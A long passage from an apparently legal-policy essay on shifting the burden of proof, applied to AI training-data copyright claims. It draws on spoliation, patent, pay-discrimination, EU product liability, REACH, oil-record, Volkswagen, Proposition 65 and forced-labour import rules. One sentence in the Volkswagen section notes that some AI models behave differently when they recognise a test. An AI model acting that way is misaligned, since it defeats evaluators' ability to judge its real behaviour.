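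The intent requirement rests on the reasoning that careless people lose favourable evidence as readily as unfavourable evidence, so a careless loss reveals little about what the evidence showed. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. As Porat and Stein emphasised, the loss harmed the claimant whatever the record contained, which is another reason to act against the careless party. The Second Circuit left its older, laxer rule in place for evidence that is not electronic. A New York developer could therefore face an adverse inference for negligently shredding a printed list of titles, but not for negligently deleting the same list from a server.

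Courts can use milder remedies when they find harm without intent. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes cases in which judges let both sides present evidence about the loss to the jury, or barred a party from describing what a missing stretch of video had shown. It warns that presenting evidence about the loss can have the same effect as an adverse inference instruction, because jurors who hear about deleted files may draw the conclusion that the rule forbids the judge to suggest.

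In AI training, when a developer deleted its data matters at least as much as why. A developer might delete its raw text on a fixed schedule six months after training, before the novelist has written to complain. The duty to preserve evidence begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and deleting files under a routine policy counts against a finding of intent. The novelist could reply that any developer training on books now expects authors to sue, especially since deleted data has already become an issue in AI lawsuits. Whether expecting lawsuits in general creates a duty to a particular author is open to argument.

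### Records the defendant never kept

Rule 37(e) does not cover records that never existed, which was the workers' problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson et al. v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946). About 1,200 people worked at the company's plant in Michigan. They punched in during the 14 minutes before a shift, walked to their benches, put on aprons, greased their arms and sharpened tools. The company paid them only from the scheduled start, and by rounding the clock times, it could leave out as much as 56 minutes a day. The time clocks recorded when people arrived but not how long they spent walking and preparing.

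An appeals court dismissed the workers' claim because they could offer only an estimated average. The Supreme Court thought requiring more than that would make the burden "an impossible hurdle" and set out a different procedure.

1. The worker must prove that she did work for which the employer did not properly pay her.
2. She must bring enough evidence to show the amount of work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
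3. The employer must then bring evidence of the precise amount, or evidence that her inference is unreasonable.
4. If the employer brings neither, the court may award damages that are only approximate.

Suppose a worker testifies convincingly that she spent ten minutes a day preparing, on 250 days a year, or about 42 hours in total. If the employer has no records and cannot otherwise rebut her testimony, the court can award her 42 hours' pay, even though an accurate record might have shown 30. If the employer had timed its workers and found they needed six minutes, it could get the award reduced to 25 hours.

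The Court shifted the burden mainly because the employer had a statutory duty to keep records of hours. If workers lost their cases whenever records were missing, employers would profit from breaking that duty. The employer's motive doesn't matter under *Mt. Clemens*. Even an employer that honestly misunderstood which activities counted as work cannot object to an approximate award, whereas under Rule 37(e) an honest mistake defeats the presumption.

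The workers still had to prove the first step in the ordinary way, and they failed to do so for much of their claim. The Court accepted that productive work began at the scheduled times and that the workers had not proved the company made them wait before and after shifts. Only their claim for time spent walking and preparing survived, and the employer could still argue that some of that time was too brief to count. Congress removed most such time from the wage statute in 1947, but the procedure for proving hours remained. The U.S. Department of Labor (2020) relied on it in defending an award of overtime against a company that had not tracked its workers' actual hours.

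*Mt. Clemens* therefore makes it easier to prove the amount of a loss, but only after the claimant has proved that the loss occurred. An author who had shown that a developer used her books could rely on it to estimate how many. The novelist's dispute is over whether the developer used her book at all, which she would have to prove first. She would also need a law that required the developer to keep a list of titles. Without such a law, the developer has broken no duty, and much of the Court's reason for shifting the burden no longer applies.

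### Processes that only the manufacturer can see

Patent law comes closer to the novelist's situation because it has a presumption about whether a violation occurred. A company can patent a way of making a chemical without patenting the chemical itself. If a competitor imports the same chemical from a factory abroad, the patent holder can buy and analyse a sample but may still be unable to tell how the factory made it.

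Congress dealt with this in 1988 by adding section 295 to the patent statute (United States Code, 2021). A court presumes that the manufacturer used the patented process if it finds a "substantial likelihood" of that use and finds that the patent holder made a reasonable effort to discover the process actually used but could not. Whoever denies that the patented process was used then has to prove it. This presumption is stronger than the ordinary federal kind under Rule 301 because it moves the burden of persuasion.

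Congressional committees gave examples of what would show a substantial likelihood that the patented process was used. A chemical process may leave a pattern of impurities that identifies it, or the patented process may be so much more efficient than any other that no competitor could afford to use a different one.

Courts have required this kind of evidence, according to IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020), written by lawyers who were defending an accused company in one of the cases it discusses. In *Aventis v. Barr*, the patent holder failed because its expert said only that the supplier might have used the process. In *Syngenta v. Willowood*, the patent holder's expert combined laboratory tests, admissions and an argument about what made commercial sense, and the patent holder succeeded even though the supplier's president denied using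 the process.

The second condition also takes substantial effort to meet. One court held that sending letters to the defendants was not a reasonable effort, then changed its mind after the patent holder sent a witness to the supplier's factories. In another case, the patent holder satisfied the court only after inspecting facilities, watching the process, testing samples and questioning the defendant's officials under oath. Patent holders who wait too long can lose the chance to use section 295. A Texas court refused to let one raise it at the very end of discovery because the accused company would have had no fair opportunity to gather evidence in reply.

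By 2020, after 32 years, only 47 decisions had cited the section. Few patent holders may be able to meet the conditions, or the prospect of a shifted burden may persuade manufacturers to reveal their process before a court has to rule.

"Substantial likelihood" has to mean less than "more likely than not" if the presumption is to be worth much, because a patent holder who could show that infringement was more likely than not would already win under the ordinary rule. Suppose a court would accept a probability of 0.35. A patent holder whose evidence puts the probability of infringement at 0.4 would lose under the ordinary rule but win under section 295 if the manufacturer stays silent. The novelist's subplot, at about 0.31 on the earlier figures, would fall just short. She would have stronger evidence, similar to an impurity, if the chatbot repeated a misspelt street name that appears only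 in the printed edition of her book.

Several proposals on AI training follow the structure of section 295, but the analogy is imperfect because a developer may find it harder than a manufacturer to disprove the claim. A factory usually repeats its process, so a manufacturer accused of using the patented method can invite an inspector to watch it use a different one. A developer trained its model once, perhaps years ago, and may have nothing to show an inspector unless it kept records at the time.

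### Decisions that nobody outside can explain

Employment law has shifted the burden of proof in a similar way where the employer's reasoning is secret. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice considered a Danish company that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Men earned almost 7 per cent more than women on average, but the women could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements, so they could not identify the criterion that had disadvantaged them.

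The court held that the burden of proof falls on the employer when its pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. In practice it has to explain how it sets pay, which makes the system transparent.

The statistical condition protects employers whose pay is secret but equal, but it also limits who can use the rule. A union at a large company may be able to collect enough wages to compare, but an applicant rejected by an automated hiring tool sees only her own result.

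The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 removes that obstacle in some cases. Article 18 keeps the usual rule that a worker must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. But an employer that has not carried out the directive's transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker offers no statistics. These duties include explaining how it sets pay and, for larger employers, reporting the pay gap between men and women. The employer avoids this burden only if it proves that its breach was manifestly unintentional and minor.

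Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a legislature copied the second route for AI training, a developer that had failed to publish a required list of sources would have to prove that it had not used the novelist's book. The developer would also have to show that its failure was innocent, whereas Rule 37(e) requires the claimant to show that the defendant's failure was deliberate.

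### How the EU applied these ideas to AI

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims in which national law requires the victim to prove fault. Under the proposal, courts could order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system to someone with a plausible claim, and would presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Courts would also presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused her harm. The defendant could rebut this presumption.

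For example, a company might have neglected a legal duty to check a recruitment tool's training data. A rejected applicant would have had to prove the neglect and her loss, but not that the unchecked data led the model to reject her. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered that link excessively difficult for her to prove.

In *AI Liability*, a policy brief from the European policy think tank cep, Matthias Kullas welcomed the presumption because AI systems are complex and opaque. He thought the disclosure duty could prevent hopeless lawsuits but intruded too far on member states whose legal systems have no such duty. He also doubted that the EU had the power to adopt the directive as an internal market measure. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. National rules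 of proof therefore still apply to victims' fault-based claims.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, established a disclosure duty and several presumptions for defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. A victim need not prove fault, but Article 10 requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

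Under that duty, the defendant may have to compile a new document from the evidence it holds, as well as hand over files. A court can also require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Courts can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may attend a hearing.

Article 10 then creates five presumptions. It gives the defendant the right to rebut each one but doesn't specify how, so the last column gives examples.

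| Trigger | What the court presumes | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | Reliable tests showing that the product was safe |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Proof that the product was just as safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective | Proof that a vandal had altered the product |
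| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Proof of a different cause |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof that the defect or link did not exist, or that proving it was not so difficult |

The first presumption resembles *Armory*. Unlike Rule 37(e), it does not require the claimant to show why the defendant failed to disclose. The second extends the logic of *Mt. Clemens* to products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. The fifth addresses opacity, as *Danfoss* did. A claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

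How much the fifth presumption helps a claimant depends on the country, because the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. That standard is often a high degree of probability. If a court normally needs to be 90 per cent sure that a product was defective and is only 60 per cent sure, the claimant loses under the ordinary rule but can obtain the presumption. Where the ordinary standard is "more likely than not", a claimant who can show that a defect was likely may hardly need the presumption.

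Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive, according to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*. The directive covers only products placed on the market after that date, so no court has yet applied the new presumptions to a product it covers. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive*, a law firm's guide, describes disclosure as familiar to companies used to English or Irish courts but very limited until now in many other member states. National laws should contain the same five triggers, because the directive forbids stricter or looser rules, but they may differ on matters it leaves open, such as how specific a request for evidence has to be.

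The directive would not help the novelist, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally, but not purely economic losses, such as a licence fee that a developer never paid. The withdrawn proposal would probably not have helped her either, because its presumption linked a defendant's fault to an AI system's output, and her complaint is about what went into the system.

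### Testing the triggers on a robot accident

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022) examines what a victim's expert could prove after an accident involving AI. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, who worked for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, invented three detailed accidents for the paper. In one, a baby's guardian parks a colourful stroller in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner and turns to look at a shop window. An autonomous street-cleaning robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

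Many things could have gone wrong. The vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner, perhaps because a software update made the robot ignore objects it was less sure of. Vandals could have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or an attacker could have taken control of it. The city or its contractor might have failed to install a fix the manufacturer had supplied.

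With full access to the robot's records, the expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. If the sensors' raw data looked normal, she might also rule out interference with them. She could then connect the failed detection with the robot's decision to keep moving. But she could not rule out that the stroller had rolled into the robot's path because its brake was off. The manufacturer might also show that the same robot stopped correctly in an almost identical scene with slightly different lighting.

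Under the Product Liability Directive, the victim would probably not need to settle all of this. An injured baby and a broken stroller make the claim plausible, so the manufacturer would have to disclose the detection list and sensor data. If it withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If it produced them and the stroller was missing from the list, the expert could argue that a defect was likely and that the model's complexity made full proof excessively difficult. The successful test in different lighting would rebut this only weakly, because a robot that misses strollers only in certain light may still be defective.

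A robot that never recorded what it detected is a harder case, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a safety rule required the robot to have a means of logging, the lack of one triggers the second presumption. Otherwise the victim has to argue that driving into a parked stroller is an obvious malfunction, and the manufacturer will reply that the stroller was not parked. The guardian was looking at a shop window and may not have seen whether it moved. Finding the stroller's brake on might decide the case, but if the brake was off, the court could be left with no likely explanation, and the victim would lose.

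Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof. Their scenarios support the claim that proof can be very hard even when the defendant cooperates. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose situations with no insurance to pay the victim and no contract to rely on. The stroller case is also easier than most untraceable violations, because everyone knows a collision took place.

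### A proposed presumption that AI malfunctioned

In 2025 the business-law scholars Hiller and Sewell proposed a broader presumption for American courts. It would apply when someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The court would presume that the system malfunctioned, and its developer or vendor could rebut this by explaining how the system reached its decision. They base the proposal on the Supreme Court's past use of presumptions to reflect probability and fairness, and on the view that those who can best explain a system should have to do so.

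They develop the proposal for claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. If an opaque screening tool rejected a job applicant, the court would presume that the tool was flawed and, on that basis, that it had a discriminatory effect. To win, the company would have to explain its decisions, as in *Danfoss*.

The trigger is much easier to meet than the one in *Danfoss*. Its three conditions describe the type of system and its use, and none requires a sign that the particular system treated anyone wrongly. An employer with an opaque but accurate tool would meet them as easily as one with a biased tool. Hiller and Sewell can answer that certain kinds of AI are biased so often that the presumption would usually be correct. That depends on how common bias is among the systems the presumption covers, which probably varies a great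 deal between, for example, screening tools and medical scanners.

The presumption may also be hard to rebut. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that even the people who built a complex model may be unable to explain how it reached a decision. If only an explanation can rebut the presumption, an honest developer may lose because it can't explain the decision, just as the claimant would have lost without the presumption. The proposal would then come close to automatic liability for using opaque AI in important decisions. Some people would welcome that as a reason to choose simpler systems. But Kaplow's concern about chilling lawful conduct is relevant here, because companies may also abandon opaque systems that make better decisions than the people they replaced.

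Test evidence could make it more realistic for a company to rebut a presumption. Rane (2026), discussing how courts should treat AI, lists independent tests on a representative sample of real uses among the reasons for rebutting one, together with data and code that others can verify. Such tests would show how a system generally behaves. They would give a company that had commissioned them some evidence to offer the court, although it could remain uncertain whether the system went wrong for a particular applicant.

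Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts instead extend negligence law to economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. Courts would also adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets suspicious behaviour stand in for proof of a specific flaw. A chatbot that defrauded a customer might qualify, but an ordinary rejection letter from a screening tool probably would not. This approach therefore protects developers better but would not help many of the applicants Hiller and Sewell have in mind.

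### The conditions these rules share

Outside the Hiller and Sewell proposal, the claimant must almost always establish something about her own case before a court helps her. The boy had an empty socket, the pottery workers proved unpaid work, and a patent holder needs something like a telltale impurity. The required evidence tends to be stronger when the court will presume the violation itself. The courts in *Armory* and *Mt. Clemens* could be generous about amounts because the claimants had already proved that the defendants owed them something. The main exception is the second route in the Pay Transparency Directive, where the employer has already broken a duty to provide the information.

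The missing evidence must also be something the defendant had, or should have had. Usually a statute, a court order or a foreseeable lawsuit required the defendant to keep or produce it. Section 295 imposes no such duty, but a manufacturer almost certainly knows how it makes its own product. A developer that collected text in bulk, however, may not know whether the text included a particular novel.

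Most of the rules apply only if the claimant has no reasonable alternative. Rule 37(e) does not apply if she can replace the lost information, section 295 requires her to have made a serious effort to find the truth, and the fifth presumption in the Product Liability Directive applies only if she still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure. These conditions stop claimants from using the shift in the burden of proof as a substitute for investigation, but they also make the shift expensive to obtain. An author whose claim is worth a few thousand dollars cannot afford to send experts to a data centre.

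Finally, the defendant must have a real chance to rebut. The goldsmith could produce the stones, and a manufacturer can demonstrate its process. Where a defendant can no longer rebut, the courts and legislatures that made these rules have mostly wanted a reason to hold it responsible for that inability, such as its failure to meet a duty to keep records. The novelist's developer had no such duty in the original example. Under these precedents, an author in her position would need a law that creates the duty before a developer trains its model.

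## Environmental and import rules that make companies prove compliance

Laws on pollution, chemicals and imported goods already require companies to prove that they complied. Some are more than 30 years old, so we can see how companies respond. Companies have filed thin paperwork, settled quickly and abandoned goods, though some have actually complied.

### A presumption that a well-run plant escapes

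Suppose people living near a German chemical plant develop a lung disease and blame fumes that the wind dispersed years ago. The Bundestag's *Environmental Liability Act* (1990) makes the operators of listed types of plant pay for such harm even if they were not careless, but only if the plant caused it. A court presumes that the plant caused the harm if it was "inherently suited" to do so in the particular case. The judge considers what the plant released and in what concentration, the weather, and when and where the damage occurred. Residents who always lived upwind would probably fail this test, even if plants of that type often cause lung disease.

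The operator can escape the presumption by showing that it complied with its permit and the relevant regulations and that the plant had no disruption. If the rules required monitoring, and the monitoring from that period shows no sign of a violation, the court presumes that the operator complied. The court also presumes compliance once ten years have passed since the emission, which disadvantages people whose diseases develop slowly. The operator can also escape the presumption by showing that something else, such as a resident's smoking, was capable of causing the disease, without proving that it actually did. In all these cases the residents can still win, but they have to prove causation themselves.

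The Act helps them do that by giving them a right to information. If the facts justify suspecting the plant, they can ask the operator what the plant used and emitted, and can inspect the operator's documents if the answer seems incomplete. Secrecy rules and legitimate business interests limit this right.

The Act gives operators a strong reason to monitor their plants, because clean monitoring records defeat the presumption. It gives them less reason to do more than their permits require, even though lawful emissions can make people ill. *Enforcement of environmental liability in the case of uncertain causality*, an economic analysis of the Act, finds, based on a model rather than accident or claims data, that the presumption cannot ensure the best level of precaution when outsiders cannot observe what operators do.

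### Chemicals that companies may not sell without data

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least a tonne a year before selling it. The registration must include data on the substance's hazards and safe use, a rule often summarized as "no data, no market". Officials do not have to prove that an unregistered chemical is dangerous, because selling it without a registration is itself the violation.

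A company can still submit a file with poor data. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks that a file is complete, without judging the quality of its contents, and later examines some files in a compliance check. According to Ireland's chemicals regulator, the HSA, ECHA then either closes the check or drafts a decision listing the information the company still has to provide. A poor file therefore usually leads to a request for more data rather than a ban.

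In 2016, ECHA carried out 183 checks and asked for missing data in 168 of them, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018, it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information on 211, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Britain now runs its own version of REACH, and HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions.

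These rates probably overstate the problem, because ECHA concentrates on substances it already has concerns about. But a study for the German Environment Agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), cites evidence that a meaningful share of registration files don't meet the requirements. A more recent five-year review, summarised by EU Transition Pathways, reports that the files have improved, although many substances have still not been fully evaluated.

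Checking takes a long time. ECHA reviewed 16,100 files between 2009 and 2025, or 23.5 per cent of the total, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). A company with a weak file could therefore reasonably expect it to go unexamined for years. But these figures imply that companies have submitted about 68,500 files, and each gives officials something specific to check and a named company to ask.

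### False records and misleading tests

A company may also submit a false record. Oily water collects in a ship's engine room, and international rules allow the crew to pump it overboard only after equipment has reduced the oil to 15 parts per million. The crew must log each discharge in an oil record book. Treatment takes time and money, and a crew can avoid it by fitting a bypass, which sailors call a "magic pipe". The oil then disperses, usually with no witness except the crew. The United States generally cannot prosecute such a discharge by a foreign ship in international waters.

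American prosecutors therefore bring charges over the false record. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that a foreign ship must have an accurate oil record book when it enters an American port. A crew that brings in a false book commits an offence in that port, wherever the oil went overboard.

Under this approach, the government must still prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but it has an easier fact to prove. Inspectors can compare the book with the ship's tanks, pipes and equipment logs. Crew members also have a reason to talk, because a court can award an informant up to half of the fine. Princess Cruise Lines agreed in 2016 to plead guilty and pay $40 million after a newly hired engineer reported a magic pipe on one of its ships. Prosecutors could charge a false entry only because the law already required the ship to keep the book.

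Carmakers in the United States must show that a model meets emission limits before they sell it, so the burden of proof was already on Volkswagen when its diesel cars passed the official test. The cars' software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015.

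Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted to the software, known as a defeat device, only when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Requiring proof before sale had failed for years because Volkswagen knew what the test looked like, and it eventually worked because an outsider ran a different test and the company needed another approval. AI developers have a related problem because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

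### Making a business prove that an exposure is safe

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 listed chemicals. A claimant must show that the business exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning. The business can then defend itself by proving that the exposure was too low to require one. For a chemical that causes cancer, it must prove that a lifetime of exposure at that level would pose no significant risk. The business bears the full burden of persuasion on this question, which scientists often cannot settle.

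Private citizens and organisations can sue in the public interest. They must first give the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice, with facts supporting the claim, and can sue only if no prosecutor has taken up the case, according to an analysis of a reform bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026).

About 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 Proposition 65 notices in 2024, according to the National Law Review. Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports more than 5,000 notices for 2025, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports over 2,600 more by July 2026.

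Most of the public figures on money come from settlements. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a position paper from a business lobby that wants the law reformed, cites official data showing more than 1,300 settlements in 2024, worth $101.5 million, or about $78,000 each on average. In 2022 there were about 890, worth $26.8 million. Legal fees and costs took 77.5 per cent of the $35.2 million that businesses paid in 2018, according to the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018*.

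If a business would have to spend $300,000 on toxicologists and lawyers to prove its product is safe, it would do better to settle for $78,000, even if it is confident of the product's safety. A business with a dangerous product would also do better to settle, so the number of settlements is weak evidence of how many products are unsafe. Printing a warning on everything is cheaper still. CalChamber complains that consumers have stopped paying attention to the labels. It has an interest in saying so, but businesses do have an incentive to warn about harmless products.

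The state's Attorney General, who also enforces the law, objects to some of the private settlements. A 2024 settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee allowed mercury exposure to increase without requiring a warning, and the court approved it anyway. LexBlog reports that the Attorney General, in an objection to one law firm, cited more than 300 similar notices about lead and at least $7.08 million in fees. The reform bill would make courts reject settlements over missing warnings unless they reduce the exposure or provide a warning.

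A federal court has also limited the law, holding in a case CalChamber brought that the state could not require cancer warnings about acrylamide in food because they would make businesses convey disputed science. California appealed in June 2025, National Law Review reported.

The burden of proof only partly causes these problems. Proposition 65 also lets uninjured people sue and recover lawyers' fees if they win or settle. The German Act lets only injured people sue, and careful operators can escape its presumption. Businesses can also comply with Proposition 65 by removing the chemical, which is one of the law's aims, but settlement totals do not measure how often they do so.

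### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour for nearly a century, but it hardly enforced the ban for most of that time. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a cotton shirt whether the people who picked the cotton were free to leave. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, therefore presumes that goods were made with forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on an official list. The list had 144 names in February 2026, according to *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026), and the government added 43 more that summer.

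In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026), members of Congress from both parties argued that the presumption is necessary because nobody can carry out independent, trustworthy audits of working conditions in China. But the lack of audits also makes it hard for an honest importer to prove compliance, so the burden of proof alone decides many of these cases.

An importer whose goods customs has stopped can argue that the Act does not apply because the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can accept that there is a link and prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved. That standard lies between more likely than not and beyond reasonable doubt. McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) warn in *New Compliance Tools*, a law firm's summary of customs guidance issued in June, that missing information about a single supplier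 can undermine an entire request based on such proof.

Importers have overwhelmingly chosen the first route. The Dispatch's *The Big Oversight Flaw for the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reported that, about six months after the Act took effect, nobody had requested a review under the clear and convincing standard. Customs had released roughly 300 shipments because their importers showed that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or to labour transfers from it. The Act requires a report to Congress whenever an importer rebuts the presumption. By autumn 2024, officials had released 4,573 shipments and sent no such reports, according to NOTUS's *Congress Tried to Address Forced Labor*.

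There were therefore no publicly known rebuttals up to that point. No comparable figure exists for later years because the official statistics do not separate rebuttals from findings that the Act did not apply (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In August 2026 the same law firm wrote that customs approves few rebuttal submissions, but it gave no number.

The overall counts are hard to compare because customs changed its definition of a shipment in January 2026. A box containing a shirt, a dress and a pair of trousers used to count as one shipment and now counts as three. The counts also include shipments that customs computers flagged but officers never physically detained. The US government's fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024.

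| Period | Source | Stopped or detained | Denied entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to autumn 2024 | NOTUS | 9,791 | 3,976 (41%) |
| Fiscal year 2025, old method | Santos and colleagues | 7,423 | 6,156 (83%) |
| Fiscal year 2025, new method | Santos and colleagues | 22,398 | 10,225 (46%) |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | McAllister and colleagues | 17,651 | 10,959 (62%) |

The last two rows must use different definitions, because the longer period has the smaller total. The release figures are clearer. Customs released about 53 per cent of the shipments it stopped up to fiscal year 2024, but only 6.5 per cent (430) of the first 6,613 it stopped in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Sectors Designated as High Priority Enforcement Under UFLPA*.

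Customs may have become stricter or better at choosing what to stop, or, as Santos and colleagues suggest, importers may have given up. Under the old method, the average shipment stopped in fiscal year 2025 was worth $25,793. If tracing the cotton through every supplier costs $40,000, an importer whose goods were made without forced labour will abandon them or send them to another country. Hay and Spier assumed that presenting evidence costs less than losing, which may often be false here. We therefore can't tell from a high refusal rate how many of the refused goods involved forced labour.

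Importers who do respond may also submit unreliable evidence. Robert Kossick, a trade lawyer, told NOTUS that supply chain maps are among the easiest things in the world to manipulate, and that some of his clients' foreign partners had offered to fabricate documents. He doubted that anything he had submitted amounted to clear and convincing evidence.

Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) describes how goods can stay on the market despite the presumption. The government put the textile company Esquel on the list in November 2024 over alleged forced labour, which Esquel denies. Three garment makers in Vietnam with close ties to Esquel have since sent at least $5 million of cotton goods to the United States, while still buying much of their cotton from it. Reuters could not establish whether those goods contained Esquel's cotton. Manufacturers commonly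 blend cotton from different sources, so the makers might not know either. One of their customers, the retailer Muji, said its suppliers had signed a pledge not to use forced labour.

Still, unlike the older ban, the Act has let customs stop thousands of shipments without proving what happened in a place its officers cannot visit. It has also given companies strong reasons to find out where their materials come from. It is much less certain that the Act has reduced forced labour. Importers can redirect goods to other markets, and the congressional letter describes significant growth in Xinjiang's export-dependent textile industry.

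### Which features would work for AI training

A chemical in a product is still there when someone complains, so anyone can buy the product and have a laboratory test it, and the business can test the same product to check the result. This makes it possible to define precisely what evidence a complainant must present first. Under one Proposition 65 consent judgment published by the California Attorney General, a laboratory result above 200 parts per million of the chemical BPS creates a rebuttable presumption that a product is not free of BPS.

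The novelist has no laboratory test, only the chatbot's ambiguous answers. A law that accepted those answers as enough initial evidence and let anyone sue would create Proposition 65's incentives without its laboratory test, which helps to explain why developers fear mass copyright suits. But the novelist could rarely use a law that required evidence as good as a laboratory result.

Forced labour is a closer comparison, because the violation is in how someone made the product and may leave no trace in the product itself. Congress therefore based the presumption on where the goods came from. A legislature could similarly presume that a developer trained on every book in a pirated collection it downloaded. The novelist would have to prove that the developer downloaded the collection and that it included her book, but not what happened to the file afterwards. Like the Xinjiang presumption, this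 would catch some innocent companies, such as a developer that deleted the collection before training. An importer can sometimes support its case with a laboratory test of where its cotton grew, but the developer would need a record of the deletion.

REACH's requirement of a file before sale would suit AI better because it doesn't depend on testing the finished product. A regulator could bar developers from releasing a model without an inventory of its training data. ECHA's experience suggests that many inventories would be poor unless officials examined them. Officials could spot a vague inventory more easily than one that omits a single novel.

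The oil record book is a useful model here. A developer that deliberately left a pirated collection out of its inventory would leave other evidence, such as download logs, storage bills, and engineers who remember the work. Prosecutors could charge the developer over the false inventory without proving that any particular book influenced the model. This depends on inspectors having access to those records or employees being willing to report. Officers can board a ship when it enters port, but an AI developer's data centre may be in another country, and deleted files leave no physical evidence comparable to a ship's bypass pipe.

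The German Act's exception to its presumption would also work for AI if a law specified the procedure in advance. A developer might avoid a presumption of use by filtering out known pirate sites, logging what it removed, and keeping the logs. An honest developer could then realistically protect itself without proving that each of millions of books was absent from its training data. The novelist would bear the remaining risk, since a copy of her book on an unknown site could pass through a filter the developer had operated perfectly.

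Timing matters more for AI than for imported goods because an importer that loses one shipment can change suppliers before the next, while a developer generally cannot remove a book's influence from a finished model without expensive retraining. REACH gave companies until 31 May 2018, more than a decade after the EU adopted it, to register the last of the chemicals already on the market. AI models are replaced much faster than chemicals, so a similar transition for AI could be shorter, perhaps one or two model generations.

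## Competition law: secret cartels, size thresholds and limits on fines

In a cartel, firms secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers instead of competing. Outsiders see only the prices, and the firms, knowing that the agreement is illegal, usually take care not to write it down. Competition authorities have learned to prove such agreements using informers and a few presumptions. But they punish cartels with heavy fines, and in some countries with prison, which limits how much they can require the accused to disprove.

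### Estimating how many cartels go undetected

Nobody can count secret cartels, so economists estimate their number from the ones authorities caught. One method uses how long those cartels lasted. If authorities catch a large share of active cartels every year, most of the known ones will have been short-lived. At a constant rate of one in six a year, for example, the average cartel lasts about six years. Bryant and Eckard applied this method in 1991 to American cases from 1961 to 1988. They put the chance of detection in any given year at 13 to 17 per cent, according to *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a review by the Spanish competition authority.

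A detection rate of 15 per cent a year would catch 56 per cent of cartels within five years and 80 per cent within ten. But the data include only cartels that came to light, so the true rate is lower if some are never found.

Ecologists use a different method to count animals they cannot see. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they can catch 100, mark them, put them back and later catch another 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds roughly 500. Ormosi (2013), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, adapted this method to cartels and estimated that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms that join one. The data cover 588 firms that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2009, including the years in which it caught each firm. The comparison with fish is imperfect, since a firm may become more careful after its first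 fine, or the Commission may watch it more closely.

Davies and Ormosi estimated harm instead of counting firms. They found that detected cartels account for at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do, and that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes. A law can therefore be useful even if authorities detect only a small share of cartels.

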